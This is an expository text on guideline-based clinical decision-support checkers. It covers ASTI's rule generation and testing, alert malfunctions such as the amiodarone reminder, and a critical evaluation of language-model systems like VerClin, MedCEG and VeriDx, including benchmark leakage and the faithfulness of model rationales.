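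| Patient's history | Physician prescribes metformin | Physician prescribes an AGI | Physician prescribes another drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug has failed yet | No comment | An AGI is a second choice; start with metformin | The guideline does not recommend this drug; start with metformin |
| Metformin has failed | No comment from this recommendation | No comment | The guideline does not recommend this drug; use metformin first and an AGI second |

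The program assembles each comment from two pieces of text. One explains what is wrong with the prescribed drug and depends on the column. The other gives the recommended treatment and depends on the row. A builder writes each piece once, and the program generates the rules that combine them. If a recommendation has N lines of treatment, a patient at the first line can receive N wrong kinds of prescription, a patient at the second line N − 1, and so on, so the number of rules is

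N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1) ÷ 2

With two lines this gives three rules, and with four lines it gives ten. Someone writing all ten by hand could easily forget one or word two inconsistently.

Lamy and colleagues encoded five French guidelines in this way, splitting the one on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, into two knowledge bases:

| Knowledge base | Recommendations entered | Rules generated | Changes after a physician's review |
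|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 50 | 119 | 3 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 27 | 102 | 3 |
| Abnormal blood fats | 17 | 73 | 2 |
| Smoking | 19 | 42 | 0 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 10 | 51 | 0 |
| Risk of blood clots | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 403 | 8 |

The builders also needed knowledge that guidelines leave out because every physician has it. Lamy and colleagues wrote eight such *generic recommendations* and reused them across the knowledge bases. For example, a physician can lower the dose of a drug that is causing side effects, should continue a treatment that works and that the patient tolerates, and should not prescribe two drugs of the same class together. In GLARE's terms, these are basic medical knowledge, but of a narrow kind. They concern how to manage any drug, so a builder doesn't have to predict which other illnesses a patient might have.

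Even the generic recommendations have exceptions. The advice to continue whatever works does not apply to smoking, because treatment can end once the patient has stopped. A physician cannot lower the dose of the antismoking drug bupropion, because its range of useful doses is too narrow. The program therefore treats the generic recommendations as defaults that a guideline can override.

ASTI, like HyperCritic, keeps medical knowledge separate from the procedures for commenting. In ASTI, those procedures are the algorithms that turn recommendations into rules. An improvement to these algorithms benefits every guideline, but a mistake in them would presumably affect every guideline too.

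Building the program took most of the effort, and entering a guideline afterward was relatively easy. But the physicians who used ASTI had to do some of the work. The rules depend on whether earlier drugs worked and whether the patient tolerated them, and electronic records usually held this information only as free text or not at all, so physicians had to enter it in dialog boxes. If a physician in a busy practice left a question unanswered, ASTI would lack the facts required to distinguish a first prescription from a second attempt.

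### Finding the mistakes

To test ASTI, its builders wrote 202 patient cases covering the situations in the guidelines, and generated 2,392 prescriptions for them, some recommended and some not. The finished program handled all of them correctly. This is evidence that the program did what its builders intended, but it can't reveal a misreading of the guidelines, because the builders would have written the same misreading into the tests.

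For every knowledge base except the one on high blood pressure, the builders therefore ran the program on nearly every combination of a limited set of patient characteristics. A second program condensed the results into a decision tree, which the builders compared with the guideline. One tree showed that they had entered fibrates as less effective than statins for all patients with abnormal blood fats. That is true for high cholesterol but not for high triglycerides, another blood fat. The recommendation was correct except for a missing condition, which a reader who knew the intended meaning could easily have filled in without noticing.

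The largest knowledge base, on high blood pressure, had too many combinations for this method, and the tree would have been too big to read. As a result, the most complicated guideline did not get one of the checks.

Finally, a physician compared all six knowledge bases with the original guidelines, reading each recommendation as an ordinary sentence. This review led to the eight changes in the table, about one for every 16 recommendations. One change corrected how the program handled diabetic patients with kidney failure. Some mistakes may well have remained, since only one physician did the review and reviewers in the earlier tests of checkers often missed what others found. None of the three methods checked the guidelines themselves, so an error in a guideline would have passed into the rules.

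### Where the guideline gives no answer

Guideline writers can leave an unusual patient to the physician's judgment, but a program that has to give an answer for every patient cannot. The number of possible cases doubles with each yes-or-no fact the program considers. Fifteen such facts, such as whether the patient has diabetes or has already tried a diuretic, give 32,768 combinations, more than any committee writes recommendations for.

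The second part of ASTI also met this problem. It guided physicians through a decision tree to a recommended treatment, and its tree for high blood pressure covered 44,571 theoretical patients. In a conference talk, Séroussi, Bouaud and colleagues (2009) said they filled the tree by combining several sources of knowledge, adding a step to complete the coverage, and settling conflicts with an expert's help. As a result, the guideline might not explicitly support what the program recommended.

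The program's recommendations fell into three groups. Some had graded research evidence behind them, others appeared in the guideline but rested on professional agreement, and the rest came from a specialist who worked on the knowledge base. A physician who rejects advice from the last group disagrees with only one specialist. If the program presents all three groups alike, the physician will probably mistake that specialist's opinion for the guideline's.

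Labeling each recommendation with its group would help. ASTI's critiquing part ended each comment with a reference, such as the page of the guideline, and similar references could serve as these labels. If a builder can't supply a page number, someone other than the guideline's writers made that decision.

The critiquing part had a smaller version of the same gap. It suggested alternatives as well as commenting on prescriptions, but sometimes every drug at the recommended stage had already failed or was one the patient could not take. The program then relaxed its rules one step at a time, first allowing second-line drugs for a patient still at the first line, then third-line ones. If no drug was left after the last step, Lamy and colleagues concluded that the guideline did not contain enough information for a decision. This order reflects how physicians usually prescribe, and stopping when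 no drug is left seems better than inventing a treatment.

The builders also left out some recommendations that they fully understood. The smoking guideline advised against hypnosis, but the electronic record had no code for it. Some advice on atrial fibrillation depended on whether the attack had lasted less than 48 hours, which changes too fast for the record to capture, or on whether it would recur in the following days, which nobody can know at the time. A physician comparing the program with the guideline noticed several of these omissions.

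### Rules that go out of date

Rules that were correct when written can become wrong as medicine changes. Work on MYCIN's knowledge base stopped in 1978. About ten years later, van der Lei and Musen noted that better drugs had replaced many of the antibiotics it recommended, and that its rules did not cover Legionnaires' disease or the infections that accompany AIDS. The program still ran normally, and a user who didn't follow the field could not tell how outdated it was.

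Rules for high blood pressure change more slowly. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, a historical review of 32 guidelines, found that professional societies had lowered the pressure at which they diagnose and treat the condition. A checker with an older threshold would accept a physician's decision not to treat some patients whom a newer guideline would treat. Updating the checker requires someone to choose between current guidelines, which still differ markedly on the target for low-risk patients.

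A knowledge base can contain an outdated rule long before most of it is outdated. Suppose that each of the 50 recommendations in ASTI's knowledge base on high blood pressure has a 5 percent chance of becoming outdated within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are still current at the end of the year is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or 8 percent. On average only two or three will have changed, so nearly all the program's comments will still be sound. But the maintainers don't know which two or three, and they have to review all 50 to find out.

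Once maintainers know that a change is needed, they can make it quickly. After Lamy and colleagues had encoded the diabetes guideline, new findings about glitazones, a class of diabetes drugs, required them to modify two rules. The work took a few hours, most of which they spent updating the test cases and running them to make sure that nothing else had broken.

The few hours do not include following research on glitazones and deciding what the new rules should be. That decision may not last. In September 2010, a few months after the paper appeared, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending sales of the glitazone rosiglitazone because of its heart risks.

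Until a hospital updates a rule, its checker may also fault physicians for following newer evidence, as the Dutch breast cancer study suggested.

### The alert for amiodarone

A rule can also stop working when the medical knowledge behind it hasn't changed. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year. The hospital's electronic record system displayed a reminder if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

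Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstruct what went wrong:

1. The record system stored each drug under a number, and the reminder looked for amiodarone under number 40.
2. In November 2009, someone changed amiodarone's number to 7099. Nobody changed the reminder.
3. Patients already on the drug kept the old number in their records, so their physicians went on receiving the reminder. Patients who started the drug later had the new number, and the reminder did not recognize it.
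4. For the first year there was no visible effect, because the reminder was not due until a patient had taken the drug for a year.
5. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly, as old patients stopped taking amiodarone and new ones started.
6. In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the system to other researchers and chose this reminder as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

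The repair took a day, but the fault had lasted more than three years. During those years the reminder appeared 23,519 times. Wright and colleagues estimated from its normal pattern before and after the fault that it should have appeared 33,293 times, so about 9,800 reminders, or 29 percent, were missing. Fewer patients than that were affected, because one patient's chart can trigger the same reminder many times. The researchers did not trace whether any of these patients were harmed.

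Nobody noticed because the decline was slow. A physician who got no reminder had no reason to suspect that one was due, and some of each physician's patients still triggered it. A monitoring program that compared each week with the previous one would probably have missed the decline too. Even a test patient could have misled the hospital, because a record created before the change would still have had number 40 and triggered the reminder. The test had to use a patient whose record was entered in the current way.

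After this discovery, Wright and colleagues graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. One graph showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had become much less frequent in 2009, then stopped until 2011. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking to the rule without specifying which values to accept, so the rule could never apply. Wright and colleagues suspect that this person meant to edit a different rule. Staff were supposed to log every change, but the log had no entry for this one, and only old backup tapes showed what had happened.

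Hospitals fix faults that produce too many alerts much sooner than faults that suppress them. When a software upgrade made reminders appear for the wrong patients, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for mammograms and cholesterol tests. Many users complained at once, and the hospital solved the problem within days. Users are good at noticing unwanted alerts but poor at noticing missing ones, yet hospitals rely on them to catch both. Of 29 hospital informatics chiefs who answered a survey, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine had found any through ongoing tests. The sample was small and not representative, but none of them was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached a user.

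Other hospitals have had similar trouble. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organizations and record systems, including changed codes and faults after upgrades. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body, so a rule might treat a cream as if the patient had swallowed it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* also lists changes in a hospital's policies and working routines as causes.

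Wright and colleagues recommend testing old rules as well as new ones after every change, in the system that physicians actually use, and monitoring how often each alert appears. This is sensible, but it means that a rule needs work every year even if its medical content never changes. A hospital with 201 alerts has to decide whether each one is still worth that work.

### What a language model could save

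Language models can draft rules from a guideline, which should reduce the work of translation. OPAL needed a form for each kind of knowledge, and ASTI needed builders who could fit each recommendation to a fixed structure. A model can start from the guideline's text instead, and it can propose a rule for a concept that no form covers.

How much time a model saves depends on which steps took longest without it. The breast cancer protocols for ONCOCIN took months because programmers and specialists worked in cycles, and a model can shorten the programmers' part. ASTI's update for glitazones took a few hours. Only two rules needed rewriting and most of the time was spent on testing, so a model that drafted both rules in a second would hardly have shortened the update.

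The drafts also need review. A model can also leave out the condition that limits a recommendation to high cholesterol, and the resulting sentence would look just as plausible. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 recommendations and a physician's review would change one in 16, as it did with ASTI. Someone would have to check all 1,000 against the guidelines to find the roughly 60 mistakes. The review would take just as long if the model made fewer mistakes than ASTI's builders, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which drafts are wrong. If rules take little effort to draft, a hospital could easily end up with more of them than its physicians have time to check.

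A model may make gaps in a guideline harder to notice. ASTI's builders knew when the guideline didn't cover something because they had to ask an expert. A model can fill the same gap with a reasonable-sounding recommendation, without any sign that it has done so. Requiring a page and an exact passage for every rule would expose many of these additions, though a reviewer would still have to check that the passage supports the rule.

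A hospital could instead skip the rules and give the model the guideline itself along with the patient's record. To update the system, it would replace the old guideline with the new one. But the model was also trained on older editions and on textbooks that repeat them, so it may still apply an old threshold. Its answers are also less predictable than a rule's, and a new version of the model can change them even if nobody has edited the guideline. This resembles the change of amiodarone's number, in that a change to one part of the system can break another without anyone noticing.

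A set of test cases like ASTI's is therefore at least as valuable with a language model as it was with rules. The hospital can rerun all the cases whenever the model, the guideline or the record system changes. A model could also write the cases, but if it drafts the rules too, it may misread a sentence the same way both times, and the tests will pass despite the error.

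## VerClin and MedCEG: guideline and evidence checks for language models

If a hospital gives a language model an entire guideline, the model has to find the parts that fit the patient. A program could instead work out which recommendations apply and pass only those to the model. VerClin, a system from the National University of Singapore and Griffith University in Australia, does this each time the model answers. MedCEG, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses formal knowledge during training, by rewarding a model for explanations that resemble a stored one. Language models do most of the encoding in both systems. For ONCOCIN, that work took specialists and programmers months.

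### From guideline text to four truth values

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai et al., 2026) describes how VerClin turns guidelines into logic. A language model writes out each guideline's *triggers*, the conditions under which it applies, and its *exclusions*, the conditions that rule it out. The model grades the triggers as strong, moderate or weak and gives the guideline a priority from critical to low, based on the risk of overlooking it. VerClin then compiles the conditions into expressions with ALL, ANY and NOT. If a condition doesn't fit the fixed vocabulary, VerClin keeps it as a sentence instead of forcing it into a broader category.

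A language model also breaks the patient's account into separate claims. Each claim records the person it concerns, the finding, the time, whether the patient affirmed or denied it, and the exact words it came from. The person matters because a patient may mention a father's heart attack, which should not count as the patient's own.

A conventional program, with no language model in it, then compares the claims with the guideline's conditions. It gives each condition one of four values:

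- *entailed*, if the account supports it;
- *contradicted*, if the account rules it out;
- *both*, if the account does each in different places, as when a nurse's note records a swollen leg and a physician's note records a normal one;
- *unknown*, if the account does neither.

NOT swaps entailed and contradicted and leaves the other two values alone. For two conditions A and B, the main combinations are:

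| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Unknown | Unknown | Entailed |
| Contradicted | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown |
| Both | Unknown | Both | Both |
| Entailed | Both | Both | Entailed |
| Contradicted | Both | Contradicted | Both |

A guideline matches at the level of its strongest entailed trigger, but an entailed exclusion cancels the match no matter how strong that trigger is. If the evidence about an exclusion conflicts, the guideline stays unresolved. An unknown exclusion does not cancel the match.

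Many conditions remain unknown only because the patient used different words from the guideline. VerClin submits these conditions to a language model only if the answer could change the guideline's result. The model must choose one of the four values and cite numbered pieces of evidence. If the evidence doesn't support the choice, the condition goes back to unknown. The conventional program then recalculates the result, so the model can decide individual conditions but not the whole match.

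### A man with chest tightness

Fan and colleagues illustrate the design with an invented patient, a 52-year-old man. For four days he has had chest tightness that comes on when he climbs stairs and goes away when he rests. He is slightly short of breath. His first troponin, a blood test for heart damage, is normal, and his electrocardiogram shows only non-specific changes. He recently took a 13-hour flight, and his left calf is a little sore. He wants to know whether he can go home.

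A long flight, a sore calf and breathlessness together raise the possibility of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. The normal troponin result doesn't exclude one, but a model that accounts for only the most likely diagnosis could cite that result and recommend going home with a follow-up appointment.

The paper doesn't print the rules for this patient, but suppose the guideline on pulmonary embolism has these:

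- strong trigger: shortness of breath AND a swollen leg;
- moderate trigger: shortness of breath AND (a recent long journey OR recent surgery);
- exclusion: a scan has already ruled out a clot.

VerClin would proceed as follows:

1. Shortness of breath and the long journey are entailed. Nobody has mentioned surgery, but the journey is enough, so the moderate trigger is entailed and the question about surgery needs no answer.
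2. Nobody has mentioned swelling, so the strong trigger is unknown. Swelling would raise the match from moderate to strong, so this question goes to a language model. The model finds only soreness, which is not swelling, and the condition stays unknown.
3. The account doesn't mention a scan either. A model checks this too, finds nothing, and the exclusion stays unknown.
4. The guideline matches at the moderate level.

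If the program had counted unknown as false, it would have treated the leg as normal. The moderate trigger would still have matched, but suppose a second guideline allows a patient to go home if the troponin is normal and NOT (the leg is swollen). The second condition would then be true just because nobody had looked at the man's leg, and the program would conclude that he may go home. In VerClin, NOT unknown is still unknown, so the second guideline doesn't match.

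How a checker should handle a missing fact depends on where its facts come from. DiscovErr could reasonably assume that a missing blood test had not been done, because an insurer's database should contain every test. A patient describing symptoms in a chat leaves out most of what a physician would check, so a finding the patient doesn't mention may still be present. Other recent systems for language models also distinguish missing findings from absent ones. *MedEinst* (2026), for example, describes a diagnostic program that marks each finding as present, absent or missing.

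After the match, language models acting as specialists review the guideline. For this man, one acts as a cardiologist and another as a specialist in blood clots. Each rates the guideline as applicable, partly applicable or not applicable, and VerClin keeps it unless all of them rate it not applicable. This is a lenient test. If three reviewers each had a 30 percent chance of wrongly accepting an irrelevant guideline, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would accept it 66 percent of the time. In practice, the reviewers kept about nine tenths of the matches.

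VerClin then sorts the accepted guidelines by

1 + priority (critical 0, high 1, medium 2, low 3) + trigger (strong 0, moderate 1, weak 2)

and puts the lowest numbers first. A critical guideline with a weak trigger gets 3, so it comes before a low-priority one with a strong trigger, which gets 4. The order reflects danger as well as likelihood, much as TraumaTIQ's estimates of harm did.

Finally, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, writes the reply using the original guideline text, the evidence for each match and the reviewers' recommendations. In the illustration, the reply recommends urgent heart tests and tests for a clot, and advises against discharge until they are complete. Fan and colleagues composed the example to show how the system should work, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 would have sent the man home or that VerClin would have kept him.

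### What VerClin's scores measure

Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with *text retrieval*, which gives the model the five most relevant passages from the same collection of guidelines. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations in which a grader marks each reply against a rubric listing what a good reply should contain or avoid. Its Hard version has 1,000 difficult conversations, and its Professional version has 525 tasks from clinicians.

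| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med (part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, default setting | 37.64 | 41.17 | 79.62 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
| GPT-5.2 with text retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

*LLMEval-Med* (2025) has 2,996 questions in five areas, based on health records and expert-designed scenarios. Fan and colleagues used 211 of them, on medical reasoning and on safety and ethics. VerClin and retrieval each gave 191 usable answers. Retrieval was two answers ahead on reasoning and VerClin was two ahead on safety, differences that could easily be chance.

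The gains on HealthBench are harder to interpret because Fan and colleagues extracted the guidelines from HealthBench's own rubrics. On the Professional version, retrieval alone raised the score from 41.17 to 69.89, far more than the 4.49 points VerClin added. This is likely in part because the guidelines contained much of what the answers were graded on. A hospital's guidelines would not match a benchmark's rubrics as closely.

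Fan and colleagues write that they left out the test data to avoid leakage. But they also describe a separate collection for each benchmark, built from material supplied with it. They report that the reviewers rejected at most 1.1 percent of guidance written for the case at hand, compared with 13.0 to 20.1 percent of guidance from other cases. If guidance for the case at hand was in the collection during scoring, the system had part of the marking scheme for the conversation it was answering. Retrieval used the same collection, so this affects the system's comparison with GPT-5.2 on its own much more than its comparison with retrieval.

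A second problem does affect that comparison. Fan and colleagues corrected VerClin's rules and vocabulary based on its failures on the target benchmarks, then froze the corrections before the final scoring. They acknowledge that the results therefore measure fitted performance, not performance on new material. On the Professional version, removing the corrections lowered VerClin's score from 74.20 to 69.45, slightly below retrieval's 69.89. So the whole advantage over retrieval may come from this fitting. The corrections might also help with new patients, but nobody has tested that.

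Two other parts of VerClin appear to contribute to its score, which fell from 74.38 to 65.56 without the language model's judgments on unknown conditions and to 68.70 without the original guideline text in the final step. Removing the part that matches typed claims raised the score by about half a point. This is the most formal part of the matching, and it contributed nothing measurable on this benchmark, though it may still make the matches easier to inspect.

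Fan and colleagues abandoned a rerun of the Hard version with the latest design because it would have needed about 36,000 more judgments, or 36 per conversation. The score of 50.44 comes from an earlier design.

VerClin doesn't check the reply that GPT-5.2 writes, so it wouldn't detect a false reason or an accepted guideline that GPT-5.2 left out despite its instructions. Here VerClin resembles the early advice programs more than ATTENDING. A physician can trace a recommendation to a guideline and to the patient's words, which shows why the guideline was relevant but not whether the model's explanation is correct.

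### MedCEG: a graph of evidence for each case

A model rewarded only for correct answers can learn shortcuts, such as picking a diagnosis that often goes with one striking word. In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore also reward the explanation, by comparing it with a graph of the key evidence in the case.

They built the graphs for about 10,000 cases in four steps:

1. They collected medical questions and kept those that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered correctly in fewer than half of 16 attempts.
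2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an answer and a rationale for each. It had up to four attempts, and they kept the first with the correct answer.
3. Three other models broke the rationale into links, such as "biopsy – confirms – carcinoma". A link entered the graph if at least two of the three had found it.
4. A model picked the point in the graph closest to the correct answer. A program traced back from there to everything that led to it, and removed shortcuts: if A leads to B and B to C, it deleted a direct link from A to C.

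So the reference is an explanation by another model that got the answer right. Mu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the rationales against the published case reports behind them and found that the rationales covered 82 percent of the key evidence on average. That is fairly good, but the missing evidence could include the finding that rules out the main alternative. The last step can also delete a true cause. For example, smoking damages the arteries both directly and by raising blood pressure, and a graph with both routes would lose the direct one.

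Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from explanations that another model had written from the full graphs. In the second, it wrote eight answers to each question, and a program scored each answer and adjusted the model towards the better ones. The score for reasoning has three parts, all measured against the reduced graph. *Node coverage* measures how closely the explanation's concepts match those in the graph. *Structural correctness* is the share of the graph's links that appear in the explanation. *Chain completeness* is the share of the graph's links that appear and join into one connected piece.

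reasoning = 0.5 × nodes + 0.3 × links + 0.2 × chain

total = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.6 × answer + 0.1 × format

Suppose the graph for the man with chest tightness had four links: the long flight slowed the blood in his legs, the slow blood formed a clot, the clot travelled to a lung, and the blocked lung made him breathless. A model mentions all five concepts but leaves out how the clot reached the lung. It gets 1 for nodes and 3/4 for links. The longest connected piece has two links, so it gets 2/4 for the chain:

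0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.825

With the correct diagnosis and format, its total is about 0.95. A model with the correct diagnosis and none of the reasoning would get 0.7, while one with perfect reasoning and the wrong diagnosis would get 0.4. The answer therefore still counts for more than the reasoning, and the graph mostly affects how equally correct answers rank against each other.

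All three parts of the reasoning score measure how much of the graph the explanation contains, and none deducts points for anything else in the explanation. If the model added the false claim that a normal troponin rules out a clot, its score would stay at 0.825. The program also matches phrases by the similarity of their numerical representations. Such methods often rate opposites as similar, so "raises potassium" might pass for "lowers potassium". The chain measure ignores the direction of the links, so it checks that they connect but not that they lead from the evidence to the conclusion.

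### How well MedCEG did, and how valid its reasoning was

Accuracy rose on all six tests (in percent):

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61.59 | 71.96 | 75.41 |
| MedBullets | 44.48 | 59.09 | 63.64 |
| MedCase | 16.83 | 28.65 | 31.55 |
| MMLU, health | 73.00 | 80.44 | 81.18 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 51.71 | 57.82 | 62.22 |
| DiagArena | 35.63 | 47.54 | 50.16 |
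| Mean | 47.21 | 57.58 | 60.69 |

Imitating good explanations accounts for about 10 of the 13 points gained, and the stage with the graph reward accounts for about 3. (Mu and colleagues report an average of 58.59 for the first three tests, but the three scores average 56.87.) AlphaMed, a model of the same size whose training rewarded only answers, scored the same as MedCEG on MedQA and three points higher on MMLU-Pro, so a model can evidently reach this accuracy without any reward for its reasoning.

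The case for MedCEG therefore depends more on the quality of its explanations. Mu and colleagues sampled 2,000 correct answers from each of five models. Three language models graded the explanations from 0 to 2 on logic, factual accuracy, faithfulness to the case, clarity and use of the information. MedCEG averaged 8.64 out of 10, and the next best model averaged 7.89. AlphaMed averaged only 0.98 out of 2 for logic, so two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in the quality of their explanations.

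Because the sample contained only correct answers, these grades don't show how persuasive MedCEG is when it is wrong. The judges also may not have been independent. The paper names GPT-5 as the third judge in one place and Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. Gemini wrote the reference explanations, so if Gemini was the third judge, it graded a model that had learned to produce explanations like its own.

Human experts graded 500 of the explanations, and the automatic grade was within half a point of theirs in 73.6 percent of comparisons. Half a point is a loose margin for a criterion with a range of two points.

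The experts could miss errors too. One case concerns a young man whose hands turn white and wrinkled in water, and whose biopsy shows widened sweat ducts. The expert gave MedCEG's explanation full marks on all five criteria. But the explanation argues against one option on the grounds that the case doesn't specifically involve the palms, although the examination had found changes on the thenar eminence, the fleshy part of the palm below the thumb. The explanation had listed that finding earlier. The error didn't affect the diagnosis and is easy to overlook in a long, orderly text, which may be why the expert missed it.

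A single graph per case also causes trouble when a case has more than one good route to an answer. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) point out in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* that British and Brazilian guidelines reach the same advice on troponin testing through different steps. Rewarding only one route treats the other as a mistake. In their experiments on cancer guidelines, a model that learned one annotated route per case followed guidelines better than a model that learned only answers (71.3 against 53.1), but its accuracy was much lower (64.0 against 78.0).

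The paper's method, GUIDER, compares each explanation with four routes that the model generates, and gives credit for the route only if the answer is correct. It scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for following guidelines. However, GUIDER gives more weight to generated routes that overlap more with the annotated one, so a valid route that shares no steps with the annotated one gets no credit.

### Checking a proposed diagnosis, and training on the rules

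*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) is closer to a critiquing system, because it comments on what the model proposes. It treats each diagnosis the model suggests as creating obligations. A model that suggests pulmonary embolism, for instance, should look for imaging evidence and consider other causes of breathlessness. The obligations come from physician-reviewed disease profiles, which Cao and Chen derived from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease. VeriDx marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated, and a missing result counts as unresolved. It can then revise the model's work in limited ways, such as adding a test, but it removes a diagnosis only if explicit evidence counts against it.

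Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 difficult lung cases, with the evidence presented in three stages. With VeriDx, GPT-5.5's score for revising its diagnoses rose from 0.30 to 0.68, and its score for choosing tests from 0.24 to 0.64. Its score for the final diagnosis rose less, from 0.60 to 0.71. One language model did the grading, and another extracted the claims that VeriDx checked, so a sentence misread early on could distort everything after it.

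VeriDx depends on the model's first suggestions more than VerClin does. If a model suggested only pneumonia for a breathless patient, VeriDx would bring up an embolism only if the profile for pneumonia listed it as an alternative. VerClin starts from the patient's account and could match the guideline on embolism whatever the model suggested.

Other groups train the model on the guideline's rules. In *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models turned 841 guideline documents into 2,793 small programs. Running a program on an invented patient gives the correct recommendation, and running it again with one finding changed shows whether the recommendation should change. For example, a rule may allow metformin for a patient whose kidney filtration rate is 60 and forbid it below 30. The model trains on questions about what to recommend and about whether a changed finding alters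 the recommendation.

Shen and colleagues tested MedGuideX on guidelines it had not been trained on, and supplied the guideline passage with each question. In 100 cases where a changed finding called for a new recommendation, MedGuideX gave the correct new recommendation in 61, and was correct both before and after the change in 51. Over all 300 questions, it recommended the correct action 68.3 percent of the time, but its written reasoning supported the correct action in only 59 to 60 percent. Roughly one in seven or eight correct recommendations therefore came with faulty or incomplete reasoning.

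VerClin also tested an added reward for explanations that a language model judged consistent with the guideline. Average accuracy on four other tests fell from 58.85 to 56.15 percent. MedCEG's reward for reasoning had the opposite effect, so the benefit probably depends on how the reward is built.

Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, chose rules that leave no room for judgment, such as SOFA, which scores organ failure from 0 to 24 using laboratory values and treatments. After training on 15,000 worked examples, a small model applied the rules almost perfectly. It also learned selected exceptions, in which a chronic illness or a treatment changes an organ's score. It did poorly at warning of sepsis, which required predicting the next day's values. Its best F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.309.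 Staniek and colleagues stress that a correct chain of steps doesn't prove the steps produced the prediction.

The five systems test different things:

| System | What it checks | Against what | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerClin | The patient's account, before the model replies | Conditions and exclusions from guidelines | Match with a guideline |
| MedCEG | The model's explanation, during training | One graph per case, from another model's explanation | Resemblance to a reference explanation |
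| VeriDx | The diagnoses, evidence and tests the model proposes | A guideline-based profile of each disease | Match with a guideline |
| MedGuideX | The recommendation, before and after one finding changes | Programs made from guidelines | Match with a guideline |
| The model of Staniek and colleagues | Each step of a score | Fixed scoring rules | Match with a guideline |

MedGuideX comes closest to testing a cause, because it tests whether a finding changes the recommendation when it should. But it tests the finding's effect on the recommendation, not the drug's effect on the patient. A model could learn that metformin is forbidden below an eGFR of 30 and still wrongly explain what the drug does in failing kidneys.

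Suppose a model advises a patient on captopril to have his potassium measured "because captopril lowers it". The advice is right, but captopril tends to raise potassium. VerClin would not examine the sentence. VeriDx would find that the model had requested the test, but would detect the false reason only if a profile contained the correct one. MedCEG's reward would be lower if the graph included the correct link and the explanation lacked it, but after training there is no graph to compare with. A checker needs the fact that captopril raises potassium, and must compare the direction of that effect with the one the model stated, to catch the error.

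## Testing the causal claims in a model's rationale

A checker that stores the effect of captopril on potassium can catch a model that states the opposite. But a causal claim can also go wrong in ways that no list of drug effects will reveal, so a checker has three questions to answer:

- Is the claim true in medicine?
- Does it hold for this patient?
- Did it produce the model's answer?

A causal claim in a model's rationale raises three questions, each needing different evidence. Trials and pharmacology show whether spironolactone, a diuretic used for heart failure, raises potassium, and a knowledge base can store the result. Whether it raised one woman's potassium depends on the dates, doses and test results in her record, and on what else could have raised it. Whether the claim produced the model's answer is a question about faithfulness. Medical facts can't answer it, so someone has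 to alter the case and run the model again.

A model's advice can match a guideline even if its causal claim is false, it missed the cause of the patient's problem, or its stated reasons didn't produce the advice. Suppose a guideline recommends stopping spironolactone whenever potassium is above 6, whatever the cause, because the drug makes any excess worse. A model could give the same advice while claiming that spironolactone lowers potassium, after overlooking the real cause of the high potassium, or because a nurse had already written "stop spironolactone?" in the chart.

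### A high potassium and its rival causes

Suppose a 76-year-old woman has heart failure and failing kidneys. She has taken spironolactone for two years and lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, for longer. Her potassium was 4.9 in January. Six days ago she started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a bladder infection, and today her potassium is 6.2, high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. A language model reviews the chart and gives this rationale: "Her potassium is high because spironolactone stops the kidneys from excreting it. Stopping the drug will bring it back to normal."

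The rationale contains three causal claims, and a fourth is implied whenever a model offers a reason for its advice:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone reduces the excretion of potassium | Look up the drug's effect and its direction | True |
| Spironolactone caused this woman's high potassium | Compare the dates and search for other causes | Doubtful, since her potassium was normal on the drug in January |
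| Stopping it will bring the potassium back to normal | Measure again after she stops | Unknown today |
| This reasoning led the model to its advice | Change the chart and rerun the model | Unknown without the reruns |

To check the claim about her own potassium, the knowledge base needs the rival causes:

| Rival cause | Fact the knowledge base needs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Failing kidneys | They excrete less potassium | Kidney function in January and today |
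| Lisinopril | It lowers aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium | Any recent change of dose |
| Trimethoprim | It can block potassium excretion within days | The date she started it |
| Salt substitute | Many brands contain potassium chloride | Usually only her own account |
| Damaged blood sample | Burst red cells leak potassium | The laboratory's note, or a second sample |

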